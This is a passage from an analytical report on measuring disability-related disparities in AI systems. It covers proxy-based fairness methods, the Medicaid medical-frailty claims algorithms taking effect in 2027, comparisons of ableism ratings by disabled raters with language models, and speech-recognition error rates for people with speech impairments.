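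They also tried a milder assumption, that people with similar proxy values, such as incomes of $40,000 and $41,000, have a similar relationship between race and outcome. With income as the only proxy, this narrowed the range enough to suggest that lenders approved white applicants about as often as Black applicants or more often, but the size of any gap remained very unclear. The assumption does not help when the proxy is a yes-or-no flag, which has no neighbouring values. Nobody can check either assumption with the two datasets alone.

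**A small labelled sample.** Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, assume that the evaluator knows the true group of a small share of people. They combine the weighted estimate with the slope of a straight line fitted to approval against the probability of membership. In the lender's example, approval falls by 20 points as the probability of disability rises from 10% to 60%, which is equivalent to a fall of 40 points from 0% to 100%. The weighted estimate of −10 points matches the earlier explanation in which the system responds only to the flag, and the slope estimate of −40 points matches the one in which it responds only to disability.

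Testers must then use the labelled sample to check whether the system approves disabled people less often than non-disabled people with the same flag status, and whether it approves flagged people less often than unflagged people with the same disability status. If both are true, the true gap lies between −40 and −10. If the first is false, the gap is above −10 and may favour disabled people. If only the first is true, the gap is below −40.

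Elzayn and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts whether people vote, using 150,000 people in each of six US states and the recorded race of 1,500 of them. Their ranges contained the true disparity once they allowed for sampling error. The ranges were on average 3.8 times, and up to 5.5 times, narrower than those from Kallus and colleagues' method. They nearly always showed which group the disparity favoured, while the older method's ranges consistently ran from −50 to +50 points.

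However, the labelled sample may be more useful than the proxy. If the lender learned the disability status of 1,500 randomly chosen applicants, about 300 would be disabled, and it could compare approval rates within the sample. The margin of error would be about 6 points either way, much narrower than a range from −40 to −10. The proxy becomes useful when the sample is too small for that comparison but large enough for the two yes-or-no questions. It might also help when some people decline to answer, since non-response bias has to be fairly severe to reverse a direction.

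*Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) claims that an evaluator can measure fairness with several weak proxies and no labels for the sensitive attribute. It first shows how inaccurate a single proxy can be. In COMPAS, a set of records on criminal defendants, guessing race from surnames gave a measured disparity of 0.02 for a model whose true disparity was above 0.10. The guesses also made the less fair of two kinds of model look fairer.

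Their remedy is to use three proxies and study how often they agree. If each proxy gives a yes or no, each approved applicant has one of eight possible patterns of answers. The frequencies of these patterns add up to one, so the evaluator observes seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the share of approved applicants who are disabled, and the rates at which each proxy flags disabled and non-disabled people. Seven equations are enough to find them, whereas two proxies would provide only three equations for five unknowns. The evaluator does the same for refused applicants and then works out the approval rates of disabled and non-disabled applicants.

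The calculation requires each proxy to be informative and the proxies' errors to be independent, so that once we know whether a person is disabled, one proxy's prediction doesn't help us guess another's. In their experiments, Zhu and colleagues got more accurate results than with existing methods, including with proxies that were right only about 69% of the time.

The independence condition is hard to meet for disability. Suppose that three proxies each catch 90% of people with one kind of condition and 10% of people with another, and that half of disabled people have each kind. Each proxy then catches 50% of disabled people. If their mistakes were independent, all three would catch 12.5% of disabled people, but in this example all three catch 36.5%. The method would treat this extra agreement as a sign of accuracy, and the group it recovered would look more like people with the first kind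 of condition than like disabled people as a whole.

Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, generated many of the possible populations consistent with two separate datasets and calculated the disparity in each. In 25,000 simulated cases, the range of disparities always contained the true value, but it was 57 points wide on average. They also found that the average disparity across the possible populations was an almost unbiased estimate. However, its errors had a spread of about 15 points and cancelled out only over thousands of simulations, so an evaluator with one system to test could still get an estimate that is well off.

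Even a wide range of possible values can be enough to answer a question about fairness. In a standard income dataset, every possible value for the ratio of women's to men's rates of favourable outcomes was below 0.8, and US employment regulators treat a ratio below that level as a possible sign of discrimination.

Tomar asked how much missing race and sex labels affect an audit that chooses between methods for making a model fairer. The choice changed in 37% of comparisons when he hid labels, but it changed in 54% when he kept all the labels and reran the audit with different random settings and samples. An auditor who reported only the first figure would mistake ordinary noise for an effect of missing data. Tomar hid the labels only while building the models and used the full set to measure disparities, so his result does not show that an evaluator can measure a disparity without labels.

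### What disability lacks

Saleh, of the algorithm-testing company FairPlay, writes in *The Challenge of Fairness* that his field has methods for imputing race, sex and national origin, but that accurate data on disability are scarce. He suggests that regulators could advise lenders on suitable proxies. A list of approved proxies would be useful but would not provide the data that BISG needs.

BISG relies on a free reference dataset that links race to surnames, which every lender already holds. The surname list covers about 90% of the US population. Surnames are nearly useless for inferring disability. Addresses are a little better, since the American Community Survey publishes disability figures by area, but neighbourhoods differ much less in disability rates than in racial makeup.

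Under the formula for the bounds, if the disabled share of people with a given proxy value is smaller than both the group's approval rate and its refusal rate, the data are consistent with the system having approved all of the group's disabled members or none of them. With an approval rate of 66%, a proxy value narrows the range for the disabled approval rate only if more than 34% of the people who have it are disabled, and few neighbourhoods would reach that share. Separate figures for each condition would be harder still to get, because blind people, for example, would have to make up over a third of the people with some proxy value.

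Diagnosis codes, disability benefits and a phone's accessibility settings are stronger proxies, but a lender may not have them. No public table links them to disability in the way that the surname list links surnames to race. To build one, somebody would have to ask a representative sample of people whether they are disabled and record the proxies alongside their answers. The table would depend on the definition of disability used in the questions. Because people become disabled and recover, it would also go out of date faster than the surname list, which the CFPB was still using 14 years after the census it came from.

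The most valuable reference dataset would record whether people are disabled, along with every input the AI system uses. The evaluator could then run the system on those records and compare results for disabled and non-disabled people without proxies. For a lending system, the dataset would need to include detailed financial and employment histories of people who have also answered questions about disability.

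The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, does not record taxpayers' race either. Elzayn and colleagues describe a study of its audits in which researchers matched some taxpayers to voter registration files that record race. There is no comparable public register of disabled people, and many disabled people would object to one.

The second requirement is that a proxy work about equally well for different parts of the group. BISG does not fully meet this requirement even for race, because it works less well for American Indian and multiracial applicants. For disability, the differences are likely to be larger and related to the lending outcome. In Rennane and Morris's survey, disability benefits were common among people who called themselves disabled but were not counted by the Washington Group questions, and rare among people counted only by those questions. The second group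 was also more likely to have a job. A lender that used benefits as its proxy would mostly identify disabled people who were out of work, and could mistake the effect of unemployment on its decisions for the effect of disability.

It may be better to test for specific traits than for disability in general. Wang and colleagues describe audits that replaced a demographic group with a trait closer to the cause of the problem, such as skin type in face analysis or dialect in abusive-language detection. A lender could likewise test how its system treats people with employment gaps or people who apply with a screen reader. It would learn nothing about disabled people with neither trait, but it could measure the disparity for each trait exactly.

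### The privacy objection

Zhu and colleagues report growing concern about organisations that infer sensitive information without people's consent. The concern is stronger for health than for most other attributes. One of the three students in Trewin's example chose not to disclose a disability, and an employer that estimated it from other data would take that choice away. A file of estimated health conditions could also leak, or a lender could start using it to refuse people. Wrong estimates do harm too. In the worked example, 80 of the 200 flagged applicants are not disabled but would still be labelled as disabled.

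The usual reply is that a fairness test needs rates for groups and doesn't need to classify any individual. This answers part of the objection well, because the bounds require only two small tables, one with the approval rate for each proxy value and one with the disabled share. Nobody has to estimate the probability that a named person is disabled. Methods that do need individual records can use technical safeguards. Elzayn and colleagues describe how Meta, the owner of Facebook, was sued by the US government and agreed to measure racial disparities in who sees its advertisements. Meta uses a version of BISG with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the results reveal very little about any one person. It also worked with the polling company YouGov to ask users about their race, using encryption to keep individual answers hidden.

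Zhu and colleagues instead argue that evaluators should prefer inaccurate proxies, because a guess that is often wrong reveals less about the person. This protection is much weaker when the three proxies are combined. Suppose a fifth of people are disabled and three independent proxies are each right 70% of the time. A person flagged by one proxy, with the other two unknown, has a 37% probability of being disabled. For a person flagged by all three, it is 76%. Anybody who holds all three sets of guesses can do this calculation, so the protection depends on keeping the sets apart or deleting them after the test.

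Not measuring also has a drawback, since the people an AI system may harm include those who keep a condition private. That seems a good reason to accept group estimates under strict safeguards. It does not justify labelling individuals, which becomes tempting when a test finds a disparity and somebody has to correct it. In the Ally case, the agencies said they would use loan data to identify the borrowers to compensate. A settlement over disability could instead invite people to apply for compensation, which would let them decide whether to disclose.

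## Finding disabled people in Medicaid claims data

Health insurers receive a diagnosis code with almost every bill, so claims are an obvious proxy for disability. US states are about to use them to decide who keeps Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, which states run with federal money. From January 2027, a July 2025 law requires many adult members to work, study or volunteer, usually for at least 80 hours a month. The law exempts people who are "medically frail", and states will look for them largely in claims.

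The requirement applies to people aged 19 to 64 who get Medicaid through an expansion that 40 states and the District of Columbia have adopted, and to members of a few similar programmes. The expansion group has about 20 million members, according to CMS's *Medicaid Program Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026), the rule in which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency in charge, told states what to do. The law counts a person as medically frail if they

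- are blind or disabled by the Social Security definition,
- have a substance use disorder,
- have a disabling mental disorder,
- have a physical, intellectual or developmental disability that significantly impairs a basic daily activity, such as bathing, dressing or eating, or
- have a serious or complex medical condition.

States must turn these categories into lists of diagnoses that federal auditors can check. A person whose condition is not listed can ask the state to consider them, but CMS expects few such requests. The states' algorithms are mostly simple rules, such as a count of listed diagnoses. A machine-learning model trained on claims would have the same gaps in its data, and so would an evaluator who used claims to identify disabled people.

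### Where the policy stands

The June rule went further than the law by also requiring a person in one of the five categories to have a condition that significantly impaired their ability to meet the work requirement. CMS listed ADHD, asthma, diabetes and headaches among the conditions that typically would not impair it that much. States could not exempt everyone with cancer or multiple sclerosis, according to *CMS Requires More Restrictive Definition of Medical Frailty* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organisation KFF.

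On 29 October a federal judge in Boston blocked the extra test but upheld two other restrictions, according to ABC News' *Judge blocks Trump administration's Medicaid rule forcing sick recipients to prove frailty* (2026). States must reject proof of frailty if the diagnosis is more than a year old, and they may accept a person's own word only once in each continuous period of enrolment.

Two weeks later, CMS told states that they could wait until July 2027 to remove anyone but must still start checking people in January. By 20 November, four states, including California and Connecticut, planned to wait (Casolo, 2026, *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement*). Congress may also change the law, since the Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January, have said they want to roll back the requirement.

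Nebraska started its Medicaid work requirement early, in May 2026. More than nine in ten of the people due for renewal in July and August qualified, but the state denied continued coverage to 533, according to ABC News' *US gives states another 6 months before they have to remove people* (2026). Only 43 had failed to meet the requirement. Most of the others had not shown that they were working or exempt. These figures don't show how many of the 533 were ill or disabled, which is the number a fairness test would need.

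### A simulation of 17 states' rules

In *Redesigning Medicaid frailty algorithms*, Basu and Berkowitz (2026) estimated how many disabled people state frailty rules would identify. They simulated people going through the rules of 17 states, using the answers that 75,043 Medicaid members aged 19 to 64 had given to the six Census disability questions. Fourteen of the states had approved or proposed work requirements by early 2024, and the other three were comparisons. To count as frail, a simulated person had to pass up to three stages.

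1. **Diagnosis.** The person's condition must be on the state's list and must limit enough daily activities. The survey records no diagnoses, so Basu and Berkowitz matched each difficulty to groups of conditions. Difficulty walking, for example, stood for musculoskeletal and nervous system conditions. Florida's rules recognised five groups and required limits in two activities, while California's recognised 13 groups.
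2. **Claims.** The diagnosis must show up in the state's records. Basu and Berkowitz gave each person a probability of showing up that depended on their race, and lowered it by 8 points outside metropolitan areas.
3. **Certification.** Some states also require a doctor to certify the person as frail. The probability of getting a certificate again depended on race, and was 6 points lower outside metropolitan areas.

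On average, existing rules found 31.4% of the adults who reported a disability. The figure was lowest in Florida and Arizona, at 14.3%, and highest in New York, at 45.4%.

Basu and Berkowitz then tested a redesign using features that some states already have. It recognises 13 groups of conditions, requires a limitation in only one activity and drops the requirement for a doctor's certificate. It also supplements claims with records that hospitals and clinics share with each other, and exempts people automatically when the data show that they qualify. The redesigned rules found 45.6% on average, with gains in every state.

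The table shows the results by race next to the probabilities that Basu and Berkowitz assumed.

| | Assumed chance of showing up in claims | Assumed chance of certification | Found by existing rules | Found after redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 72% | 81% | 39.1% | 53.4% |
| Hispanic | 61% | 67% | 28.9% | 43.0% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 52% | 55% | 27.5% | 47.1% |
| Black | 58% | 64% | 26.2% | 41.9% |

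Existing rules also identified 41.4% of disabled white adults in metropolitan areas but 36.7% of those living elsewhere. The redesign narrowed this gap from 4.7 to 3.4 percentage points and left the equivalent gap for Black adults at about 3 points. Among American Indians and Alaska Natives, the gap widened from 10.1 to 15.4 points because the share identified rose more in metropolitan areas.

### How much the assumptions decide

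The racial gaps in the results come partly from the simulation's inputs. In a state that requires a certificate, a white person who passes the first stage has a 58% chance (0.72 × 0.81) of passing the other two, before any adjustments, compared with 37% (0.58 × 0.64) for a Black person. The simulation would therefore produce a 21-percentage-point gap between people with identical disabilities.

For the claims probabilities, Basu and Berkowitz cite a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a commercial algorithm that predicted health costs. Because Black patients used less care, the algorithm underrated their needs. For the certification probabilities, Basu and Berkowitz cite two reviews of research on racism and health. None of these sources examines how often disabled people appear in Medicaid claims. People who see doctors less often plausibly have fewer codes in their claims, but the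 simulation cannot confirm the size of the resulting gap.

The redesign was also bound to find more people, because each of its changes can only add people or leave the number the same. A rule that exempted everybody would find 100% of disabled people, so judging the redesign also requires knowing how many non-disabled people it would exempt by mistake, which the main results do not show.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the second and third stages, which depend most heavily on assumed probabilities. Basu and Berkowitz instead credit most of it to the longer list of conditions and the lower activity threshold. But by their own figures, those changes raised the share of people who pass the first stage from 49.8% to 55.8%, a factor of 1.12, while the share found rose by a factor of 1.45.

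It is also unclear which population the percentages refer to. Basu and Berkowitz say that 55.8% of Medicaid members in their data are disabled, and that 55.8% of people pass the first stage after the redesign. If these are the same people, every disabled person passes. Under the assumed probabilities, the redesigned rules would then find about two-thirds or more of disabled people in every group, not 45.6% overall.

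The numbers would be consistent if the results were shares of all members, disabled or not. Existing rules would then find 31.4 / 55.8 = 56% of disabled people, and the redesigned rules 82%. The code is public, so another researcher could check this. Until someone does, the result suggests only that claims miss a large share of disabled people, perhaps two-fifths or perhaps two-thirds.

The same ambiguity affects the projection that the redesign would identify 3.8 million more people. Basu and Berkowitz calculated this number by multiplying each state's gain by its whole expansion population. If the gain applies only to disabled people, the total should be about 2.1 million. Nearly two-fifths of the 3.8 million are in Florida, Texas and Tennessee, which have not expanded Medicaid and so do not have to impose the requirement.

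Another problem is that the comparison group makes the rules look worse than they are. As Basu and Berkowitz acknowledge, self-reported disability is broader than legal frailty. A deaf person who has no trouble with basic daily activities counts as disabled in the survey but may not be medically frail. The sample also covers Medicaid members in general, including people who qualify through disability benefits and do not need the exemption.

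But the Census questions also leave out people whom the law protects. They do not ask about substance use, and Hall and colleagues found that they miss many people with a mental illness. The simulation therefore can't show how well the rules would find these people.

### Claims checked against neurologists' examinations

A better test compares claims with what a clinician found. In *Development and Internal Validation of a Disability Algorithm for Multiple Sclerosis*, Marrie, Tan and colleagues (2021) linked health service records in the Canadian province of Manitoba to clinic data on 1,767 people with multiple sclerosis. Neurologists had examined each person and scored their disability from 0 to 10. Marrie and colleagues counted a score of 6 or more as severe. A person with a score of 6 needs support on one side to walk.

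The best simple rule flagged people as severely disabled if they had more than 90 days of home care, lived in a nursing home, or had a stay in a rehabilitation unit. Its sensitivity was 61.9%, its specificity 91% and its positive predictive value 70%. In a group of 1,000 patients, about 260 of them severely disabled, the rule would find 161, miss 99 and wrongly flag 68.

These results come from favourable conditions. Everyone in the study had a diagnosis and attended a specialist clinic, medically necessary care is free in Manitoba, and severe disability is easier to detect than milder disability. Some people may have been missed because the home care data covered only the region around Winnipeg, where 70% of the population lives. Others were probably missed because they manage without formal services. A patient who walks with a cane and gets help from a partner would have none of the three.

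In a group where only 5% of people were severely disabled, the same error rates would give a positive predictive value of about 26%.

Claims were much better at showing who had the disease. Marrie and colleagues selected their patients with a rule that requires at least three health care contacts for multiple sclerosis, and earlier research had put both its sensitivity and its positive predictive value at 99.5%. This difference matters for the Medicaid exemption because the test that the judge blocked would have required states to decide how far each person's condition limited them, which claims show poorly. Without that test, states can rely more on the diagnosis, although the law still requires some disabilities and mental disorders to reach a certain severity.

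### What happens to an audit built on claims

A claims proxy identifies disabled people only if they see doctors who record the right codes. If a system treats these people better than other disabled people, an audit using the proxy can miss a large disparity or even show one in the opposite direction. The following counts are for an invented state whose system wrongly ends some people's coverage.

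| | People | Wrongly removed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled, with a diagnosis in claims | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| Disabled, with no diagnosis in claims | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Not disabled | 4,000 | 160 | 4% |

The system wrongly removes 110 of the 1,000 disabled people, or 11%, and 4% of everybody else. But the auditor identifies only 600 of the disabled people and puts the other 400 in the comparison group. The measured error rate is then 5% for disabled people and (80 + 160) / 4,400 = 5.5% for the rest, so the system appears to treat disabled people slightly better.

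People without codes are likely to have the higher error rate in practice, because a state that cannot find a condition in its records has to ask for proof, and people who seldom see a doctor will find it harder to get. If the state exempts everybody with a listed code, an auditor who uses the same list to identify frail people will conclude that the state exempted all of them, even if it missed frail people without codes.

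An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by treating claims as an incomplete record of disability. If a survey shows how many people with and without a listed code are disabled, the evaluator could use partial identification to calculate a range of possible disparities. The range might be wide, but calculating it would not require assuming that everyone without a code is not disabled.

### Undiagnosed and late-diagnosed people

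Basu and Berkowitz point out that changing the list of codes will not find people who have never had a diagnosis. Missed diagnoses are common in some groups, including young autistic women, and more likely among people with little access to care. Proxy-based audits will therefore provide the least information about conditions that doctors often overlook and about people who rarely see a doctor.

A diagnosis can also be too old to appear in the claims a state checks. States must use claims from the preceding 12 months to check whether somebody is frail, according to *CMS Finalizes Medicaid Community Engagement Requirements Rule*, a summary by the hospital association America's Essential Hospitals. An adult whose developmental disability was diagnosed in childhood may have had no reason to see a doctor about it in the past year, so recent claims would not show it even though it is permanent.

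Repeating an audit after later diagnoses have entered the claims data would give some idea of how many disabled people the first audit missed. Suppose a state refuses someone an exemption in 2027 and a doctor diagnoses them with multiple sclerosis in 2028. An audit in 2027 would count that person as non-disabled, but a repeat in 2029 could move them to the right group. The number of people who move would be an underestimate, because people who lose Medicaid stop producing Medicaid claims, so those the system harmed most would be the least likely to get a diagnosis code.

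### Asking people and recording the answer

The alternative is to record disability directly. The federal standard for exchanging electronic health records added disability status in 2022, which gives clinics an agreed place to store a patient's answer. Staff still have to ask, and experience with race data suggests that progress may be slow. Basu and Berkowitz cite a study in which Indiana's state-wide record exchange raised the completeness of race data from 38% to 60%. Even complete clinic records would leave out people who don't visit clinics.

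Medicaid agencies can also ask everyone who applies or renews about frailty. CMS encourages states to use screening questions, according to KFF's *The Medical Frailty Exemption from Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026). When a state lacks reliable data and accepts a person's own declaration of frailty, that person must provide documents at the next renewal, typically six months later. The declarations would help an evaluator identify people whom claims miss. However, a person's coverage may depend on the answer, and some people who qualify will not realise that they do, so the declarations are not a neutral measure.

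The first half of 2027 would be a good time for states that delay enforcement to test their claims searches. They will already be sorting members into exempt and non-exempt, but nobody will lose coverage for failing the requirement. A state could draw a random sample of the members its search did not flag, ask them about their functioning and health conditions in a confidential survey, and compare the answers with their claims. This would show how many disabled people the search misses and which conditions they have. Many of the people Nebraska turned away had not returned paperwork, so a survey sent only by post would probably miss similar people. The state would have to follow up by phone or in person.

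## Recruited panels: disabled people as raters and as speakers

An evaluator who recruits a panel does not have to infer who is disabled, because people say so when they join. Some panels judge what an AI system produces or decides. Others use the system while the evaluator counts its errors. Most of the evidence from this second type of panel comes from speech recognition.

### Rating abusive comments

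Social media platforms use AI to find abusive comments. A system that misses abuse aimed at disabled people fails them even if it has no record of who is disabled. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2025) compared the judgements of several systems with those of disabled people. The study used 200 comments, of which 175 were ableist, or prejudiced against disabled people. About two-thirds of the ableist comments were implicit, such as a compliment on a blind person's fashion sense. The other 25 comments were unrelated to disability or described the writer's own experience of it.

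Phutane and colleagues recruited 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person rated up to ten comments for ableism and for toxicity (roughly, how hostile a comment is) on a scale from 1 to 10. Four language models rated the same comments, and three classifiers scored them for toxicity only. One of the classifiers was Perspective, a Google tool that many websites use for moderation.

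| Mean rating | Toxicity, ableist comments | Toxicity, other comments | Ableism, ableist comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 2.55 | 7.15 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 2.44 | 6.19 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 3.06 | 7.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 2.53 | 8.23 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 2.97 | 7.73 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 1.92 | 5.49 |
| OpenAI's classifier | 4.03 | 2.21 | |
| Microsoft's classifier | 3.39 | 1.34 | |
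| Perspective | 3.34 | 1.90 | |

Disabled people rated the ableist comments as more toxic than non-disabled people did, by about a point. The two groups rated the other comments almost the same, so the disabled raters were not harsher in general. Some of the gap may exist because the researchers found the comments by searching for remarks that disabled people had already called offensive.

The gap between disabled people's ratings and Perspective's scores is much larger, at nearly four points, but harder to interpret. Perspective estimates how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic, while the raters said how toxic it was. A platform could also make up for low scores by removing comments at a lower threshold, but only if Perspective ranked comments in roughly the same order as disabled people did. Its rank correlation with their ratings was just 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

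GPT-4's average toxicity rating for the ableist comments was closer to disabled people's than Gemini's was, but its rank correlation with their ratings was only 0.36, compared with 0.51 for Gemini. An evaluator who looked only at averages would have preferred the model that was worse at identifying which comments disabled people rated most toxic.

Some systems also made the opposite mistake of overrating ableism. One comment explained that a common word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled raters scored the comment 1.33 for ableism, while Claude scored it 6.6 and Llama 6.0. A platform that relied on the systems' ratings could delete disabled people's own advocacy.

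The 130 disabled raters produced 1,300 toxicity ratings, so each comment's average comes from only six or seven people. About 15% of the disabled participants were deaf or hard of hearing, so if the researchers assigned comments at random, roughly a third of the comments had no rater from this group. The study can show that disabled people as a whole see more hostility in these comments than Perspective does, but it provides little evidence about whether deaf people and autistic people see the same hostility. It also cannot show that Perspective is worse at detecting ableist abuse than racist abuse, because the comments included no abuse of other groups.

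### Raters in the United States and India

Newer models have since replaced all four language models, and a follow-up suggests that the results quickly went out of date. For *Disability Across Cultures*, Phutane and Vashistha (2025) had 130 disabled people in the US and 45 in India rate 100 of the comments from 0 to 10. They also tested four US models, three of them newer than those in the first study, and four Indian models.

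In the follow-up, all four US models rated the ableist comments as more toxic than US disabled people did. Gemini's average rating was 8.34, compared with 6.55 for the US raters. The two studies used different scales and sets of comments, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how much the models changed. But a developer who had used the first study to correct Gemini for underrating toxicity might have made the newer version worse. More recent models have since replaced the GPT, Gemini and Claude versions tested in the follow-up, too.

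Indian raters scored the ableist comments 6.97 for ableism on average, and US raters scored them 6.47. Indian raters also scored the harmless comments higher, by an even wider margin, so they may just have used the scale differently. Disagreements about particular comments were far larger than the half-point gap between these averages.

| Comment | Ableism rating, India | Ableism rating, US |
|---|---|---|
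| Asks whether the person's partner really loves them | 8.13 | 0.67 |
| Tells a person with ADHD that they are a superhero | 2.40 | 6.89 |
| Marvels at how positive the person is | 1.63 | 5.28 |

US raters found the first comment rude but thought it could apply to anyone. Several Indian raters said it played on the fear that a partner stays out of pity. Many US raters found the other two comments condescending, whereas Indian raters tended to find them encouraging. Phutane and Vashistha conclude that Indian participants gave more weight to the speaker's intention.

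The US models mostly agreed with the US raters on comments of this kind. Telling the models that the person lived in India made little difference to their scores. They also rated comments as less toxic in Hindi than in English, although Indian raters judged the two versions about equally. The US models gave "What is wrong with you?" an average toxicity of 8.32 in English and 3.17 in Hindi.

These disagreements make the right answer unclear. Phutane and Vashistha judge the models against the Indian ratings, which makes sense for a platform that serves India, but a global platform has no single standard. An average across both countries would describe neither group's view of the superhero comment, so an evaluator should report each group's ratings separately and say which group the system is meant to serve.

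### Speech recognition for people who stutter

Tests of speech recognition avoid most of this difficulty, because it is usually clear what a person meant to say. The standard measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in the correct text. It gives every word equal weight. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who says "how do you spell exercise". The transcript "how do you feel exercise" has an error rate of 20%, and "how to spell exercise" has one of 40%, but only the second keeps the meaning.

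Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, tested Apple's speech recognition on 91 people who stutter. The average word error rate was 19.8%, compared with about 5% for the general public on consumer systems. The average was 4.8% for people with a mild stutter, 13.6% for those with a moderate one and 49.2% for those with a severe one. Six of the 22 people in the severe group still had error rates below 10%.

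The type of stutter also mattered. People who often repeated parts of words tended to have more transcription errors, because the system wrote down the repeated syllables as extra words. People who often blocked, meaning their speech stopped for a moment, had no significant increase in transcription errors, but the voice assistant treated the silence as the end of the command. Apple's software cut off about 3% of commands from the general public but an average of 24% from the 41 people in the second phase of the study, including more than half the commands of seven of them. Word error rates measured only on complete recordings would not have shown this problem.

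Lea and colleagues found that making the assistant wait longer could reduce cut-offs to about 2.5%, but this raised the typical delay after a command from about half a second to more than two seconds. The software is several years old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but the two kinds of failure are still worth testing for separately.

### Differences by condition and severity

The largest collection of recordings for such tests comes from the Speech Accessibility Project, which the University of Illinois runs with support from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. About 2,000 people had sent in recordings by the end of September 2025. When the project began, the largest database of atypical speech included 16 people with cerebral palsy, according to a Speech Accessibility Project article (2025).

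In 2025 the project held a competition that used recordings from 524 people. Zheng and colleagues report that the winning system had a word error rate of 8.11%, less than half the 17.82% of an unmodified OpenAI system. But about three-quarters of the speech came from people with Parkinson's disease, because the project at first recruited only them. The organisers could give separate results only for Parkinson's and for ALS, a disease that progressively weakens the muscles, because too few test speakers had Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or a history of stroke.

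A later study by Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026), *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, fills part of that gap. They tested 25 systems on 11,218 of the project's recordings, and Qwen3-ASR was the most accurate. They also fine-tuned another model, Voxtral, on the project's recordings and tested it on speakers who were not in the recordings used for fine-tuning.

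| Condition | Speakers | Recordings | Word error, Qwen3-ASR | Word error, Voxtral | Word error, Voxtral after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 249 | 7,504 | 7.3% | 7.5% | 3.7% |
| ALS | 70 | 1,594 | 17.6% | 18.3% | 5.9% |
| Down syndrome | 21 | 358 | 22.7% | 25.7% | 15.2% |
| Cerebral palsy | 97 | 1,762 | 33.3% | 34.7% | 18.0% |
| All | 437 | 11,218 | 13.4% | 13.9% | 6.7% |

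Qwen3-ASR's overall error rate of 13.4% depends heavily on who took part. Two-thirds of the recordings come from people with Parkinson's, and these have the lowest error rate. If the four conditions were weighted equally, the overall rate would be 20.2%.

Fine-tuning halved Voxtral's overall error rate, but whether it made the model fairer depends on the measure. The gap in error rate between speakers with cerebral palsy and those with Parkinson's fell from 27 percentage points to 14. The ratio barely changed, with cerebral palsy speakers having 4.6 times the error rate of Parkinson's speakers before fine-tuning and 4.9 times afterwards. Microsoft's accuracy gains from using the project's recordings also varied, from 18% to 60%, depending on the speaker's disability.

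Severity makes an even bigger difference than diagnosis. Speech therapists had rated the recordings on several aspects of speech, from 1 (normal) to 7 (most severe impairment). These are Qwen3-ASR's results by average rating.

| Average rating | Recordings | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,519 | 4.4% |
| 2 | 7,111 | 11.3% |
| 3 | 1,436 | 35.7% |
| 4 | 142 | 47.7% |
| 5 | 10 | 73.6% |

The last figure is based on ten recordings and could easily be far off, but the trend is clear. Fewer than 2% of the recordings have a rating of 4 or 5, so the people for whom the system works worst hardly affect its overall score.

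Moure and colleagues also gave ten models the speaker's diagnosis and a description of how it affected their speech. This made almost no difference to some models and made others worse, so disclosing a diagnosis to these models would not help the speaker.

A second competition followed in 2026. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026) describes an entry that got 7.81% of characters wrong, against 15.26% for the organisers' baseline. Character error rates are usually lower than word error rates, so these figures are not comparable with the earlier ones.

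Nguyen and colleagues also show how a test can overstate a system's accuracy. Many people in the project read the same sentences. A fine-tuned model got 2.6% of characters wrong when new speakers read sentences that had appeared in the training data, and 6.4% wrong when they read new sentences. Recording length explained some of the difference, but most of it remained when the researchers compared recordings of similar length. On new sentences, the error rate ranged from 1.9% for the speakers whose speech another system recognized best to 30.6% for those whose speech it recognized worst.

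All the speakers in these tests have one of the project's five conditions, so the results show disparities between conditions but do not directly compare disabled with non-disabled people. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) includes a comparison group. When people read commands to a voice assistant, the average error rate was about 32% for adults with dementia and 12% for adults without cognitive impairment.

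### How many people a panel needs

Suppose an evaluator tests one voice command per person and wants to know whether an assistant fails one group more often than another. If the true failure rates are 10% and 5%, the number of people needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.10 − 0.05)² = 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025 ≈ 430.

The 1.96 sets the significance level at the usual 5%, so if the two groups had the same failure rate, the test would still show a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power, which is the chance of detecting the difference when it exists, at 80%.

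Testing seven conditions separately would therefore require about 3,000 people, plus 430 with none of the conditions for comparison. With seven tests, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 30%. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 690 people per group, or 5,500 in total. If the evaluator split each condition into three levels of severity, the 21 groups would need about 9,000 people, even without correcting for the number of tests.

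Few projects can recruit on that scale. *CANDOR* (2026), which combines several collections of impaired speech, includes 1,233 speakers from the Speech Accessibility Project: 420 with Parkinson's, 311 with ALS, 240 with cerebral palsy, 165 with Down syndrome and 97 who have had a stroke. The project has recorded more people than that and may have passed 430 for some conditions, but an evaluator who used only the speakers in *CANDOR* would have fewer than 430 for each of the five.

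Detecting larger disparities takes far fewer people. If a system failed 33% of one group and 7% of another, about the difference between people with cerebral palsy and people with Parkinson's in Moure's results, the same formula gives 34 people per group. A panel of a few dozen can therefore detect a very large disparity, but it would often miss a doubling from 5% to 10%.

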